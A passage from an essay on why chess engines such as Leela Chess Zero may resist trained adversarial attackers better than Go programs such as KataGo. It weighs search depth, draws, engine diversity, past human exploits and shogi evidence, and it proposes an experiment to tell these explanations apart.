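Search is an imperfect defense because it makes errors rarer without eliminating them. Fluri and colleagues found that Leela's inconsistent evaluations decreased roughly in inverse proportion to a power of the number of nodes searched, and their figures imply an exponent between about 0.5 and 0.9. If the trend continued, searching a thousand times as many nodes would reduce the errors by a factor of only 40 to 500. An attacker needs only one type of remaining error that it can reach, and fortresses are an obvious candidate.

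Even so, this is the best-supported reason for thinking that chess engines really are harder to exploit.

### Draws leave room for mistakes

A chess engine can make several slightly inferior moves from a level position and still draw. Under the usual Go rules, one player receives a bonus that includes half a point, so there are no ties and a one-point mistake can change the winner. An attacker therefore has to cause more damage in chess than in Go before it gains anything.

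If draws were the main protection, a trained attacker would draw many games against Leela but win few. Most fortress errors fit this pattern because they turn a win for the stronger side into a draw.

However, the attack on Go programs won by large margins. *Vision transformer* lists ten randomly chosen games between the transformer program and its attacker. The attacker won seven of them, by 61.5 to 121.5 points. It would still have won all seven if the rules had counted every result within 50 points as a draw. A chess error of similar size, such as losing a queen for nothing, would also lose the game.

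Checkmate may protect chess engines more than draws do. An attacker in Go can play badly for 200 moves and recover everything with one huge capture, because the players count the score only at the end. A chess player who falls that far behind is usually checkmated before a slow plan can work. An attacker in chess would need to keep the king safe throughout, as the fortress builders did against Rybka and early Leela.

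### Chess engines have more varied rivals

An engine can punish a rival's mistake only if it doesn't make the same one. The leading Go programs had similar networks and learned mostly by self-play, and the ring attack works against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai, Golaxy and FineArt as well as KataGo. The chess engines Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero search and evaluate positions quite differently, so each has had a better chance of exposing the other's errors.

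If competition has removed the errors that only one engine makes, the remaining weaknesses should mostly be shared. Fortresses fit this prediction too, because both engines misjudge them.

But Leela's standard networks learn from Leela's own games, so a loss to Stockfish doesn't affect them unless the developers notice the problem and change the training. Different designs can also learn the same mistake, as happened with the transformer Go program.

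Two programs can share a weakness even if an attack trained against one rarely beats the other. The original ring attacker had learned to build rings against KataGo in particular, and it won only 2.5% of its games against the transformer program at 512 visits and 6.1% against Leela Zero. After retraining, it won 78% against the transformer program, even when that program searched much more, and a human expert beat Leela Zero with the same plan. If an attack on Leela Chess Zero failed against Stockfish, researchers would need to retrain it before concluding that Stockfish didn't have the same weakness.

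### People had already found the easy exploits

Programmers fixed many of the weaknesses that anti-computer players found in chess engines. Go programs became superhuman only around 2016, so opponents had much less time to test them. If this history protects chess engines, the old anti-computer plans should no longer work, and any wins by a trained attacker should come from ideas that people never tried.

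Go programmers had also fixed some known weaknesses, but such protection is easily lost. KataGo trained on hand-made positions from a complicated opening called the flying dagger, which earlier programs had played badly. The transformer program didn't train on them, and the professional Ryan Li played the flying dagger against it and won. He agreed to avoid the opening in a second game, which the program won.

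Leela is in a similar position to the transformer program. Its first networks started from random play in 2018, so they didn't inherit the repairs that programmers had made to Fritz or Rybka. Andrew Tang could still draw against an early version by using fortresses. Thirty years of attacks on other engines explain little of Leela's robustness, except where its developers knew about the old problems and tested for them.

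Fixing known exploits may not prevent new ones either. Tseng and colleagues put KataGo through nine rounds of training against attackers, each of which had learned to beat the previous version. The final version beat all the earlier attackers when it could search. They then trained a new attacker with less than 5% of the computing power used for the final version, and it won 81% of games at 512 visits using another kind of ring. Human players found the differences between the rings minor, but KataGo hadn't learned a defence that covered them all.

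### Shogi as a test case

Shogi could help distinguish between these explanations. As in chess, players attack a king and deep search works well, but draws are rare. In 2017, AlphaZero drew 72 of 100 chess games against Stockfish and 2 of 100 shogi games against Elmo. If draws protect chess engines from being exploited, strong shogi programs should be easier to exploit than chess engines.

A famous exploit exists in shogi, where players can drop captured pieces back on the board as their own. In April 2015 the professional Chikara Akutsu left a gap in his position that led the program AWAKE to drop a bishop there. The bishop would have been hard to rescue, and AWAKE's developer resigned after only 21 moves. An amateur had already won a prize with the same trap, but the match rules didn't allow the developer to change the program in the meantime.

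This was a repeatable exploit that a much weaker player could use. It looks like the horizon effect, because the bishop gains something immediately and gets trapped later. But it isn't good evidence that draws matter, because shogi programs in 2015 were only about as strong as the best professionals. Chess programs at that stage also had exploitable weaknesses, as Kramnik showed against Deep Fritz in 2002.

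Shogi programs have become far stronger since then, and nobody seems to have published a similar exploit against the leading ones. But nobody seems to have trained an attacker against them either, so the shogi evidence has the same gap as the chess evidence. A proper test would have to attack programs for both games in the same way.

### An experiment to decide between them

Most of the design can come from the attack on KataGo. As in the test of search proposed earlier, the attacker would train against one fixed Leela network at rising node limits, up to 100,000 or more. But it would start against Leela's old, weak networks and first play the chosen one at a single node. The Go attacks suggest measuring progress after 20, 500 and 2,200 GPU-days. Twenty GPU-days were enough to find the passing trick, and after 500 the new ring attack was already winning over 60% of games at 256 visits. Since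 Leela and KataGo needed different amounts of training, the researchers should also report the attacker's training compute as a share of Leela's. The main attack on KataGo used 14% of KataGo's training compute.

Chess would require several changes:

- **Varied openings.** At one node, Leela never varies its moves, so an attacker could simply replay one winning game. Games should start from thousands of different level positions, with some kept back for the final test.
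- **A check that the attacker isn't just stronger.** Leela without search is only a strong amateur on Lichess, so an attacker that searches 600 nodes a move could outplay it. The attacker should therefore also lose to opponents Leela beats.
- **Something to learn from early on.** The Go attacker could learn even from lost games, because its network also practised predicting who would own each point. In chess, draws against weak early networks could help the attacker get started.
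- **A good model of Leela's replies.** The Go attacker predicted KataGo's moves from its network alone. Search overrules Leela's network often in tactical positions, so those predictions would get worse as the node limit rose. Running Leela's full search for every predicted reply would multiply the cost by the number of nodes. A cheaper option is to train another network to imitate the moves Leela chooses after searching.

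Without the last change, the attacker might fail at high node limits only because it expected the wrong replies. The table shows the results to expect under each explanation if the attacker keeps training at every step.

| Main reason | At one node | At 100,000 nodes | Result that would set it apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little effort | Attacker wins | Attacker still wins | Success at high node limits on a budget like the Go attack's |
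| Search corrects mistakes | Attacker wins | Attacker fails | A new network that no rival or human has tested resists equally well |
| Draws | Mostly draws | Mostly draws | The same attack wins at shogi |
| Varied rivals | Attacker wins | Attacker rarely wins | After retraining, whatever still beats Leela also beats Stockfish |
| Earlier human attacks | Attacker wins | Attacker rarely wins | The remaining wins use plans that people never tried |

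Competition and human attacks mostly tested engines that were searching, so neither gives much reason to expect an engine limited to one node to be protected. More than one explanation could also be right. For example, if the attacker won when the engine searched one node but mostly drew when it searched 10,000, both search and draws would probably be helping the engine.

The attacker would most likely beat Leela at one node but win much less often as the node limit rose, because that happened with two of the three Go exploits and Leela's known tactical errors follow the same pattern. The result is much harder to predict if the attacker learned to block the position and wait. Search is slow to correct errors in blocked positions, and the outcome would depend on whether Leela accepted the draw or, like Rybka in 2008, ruined its own position trying to avoid it.
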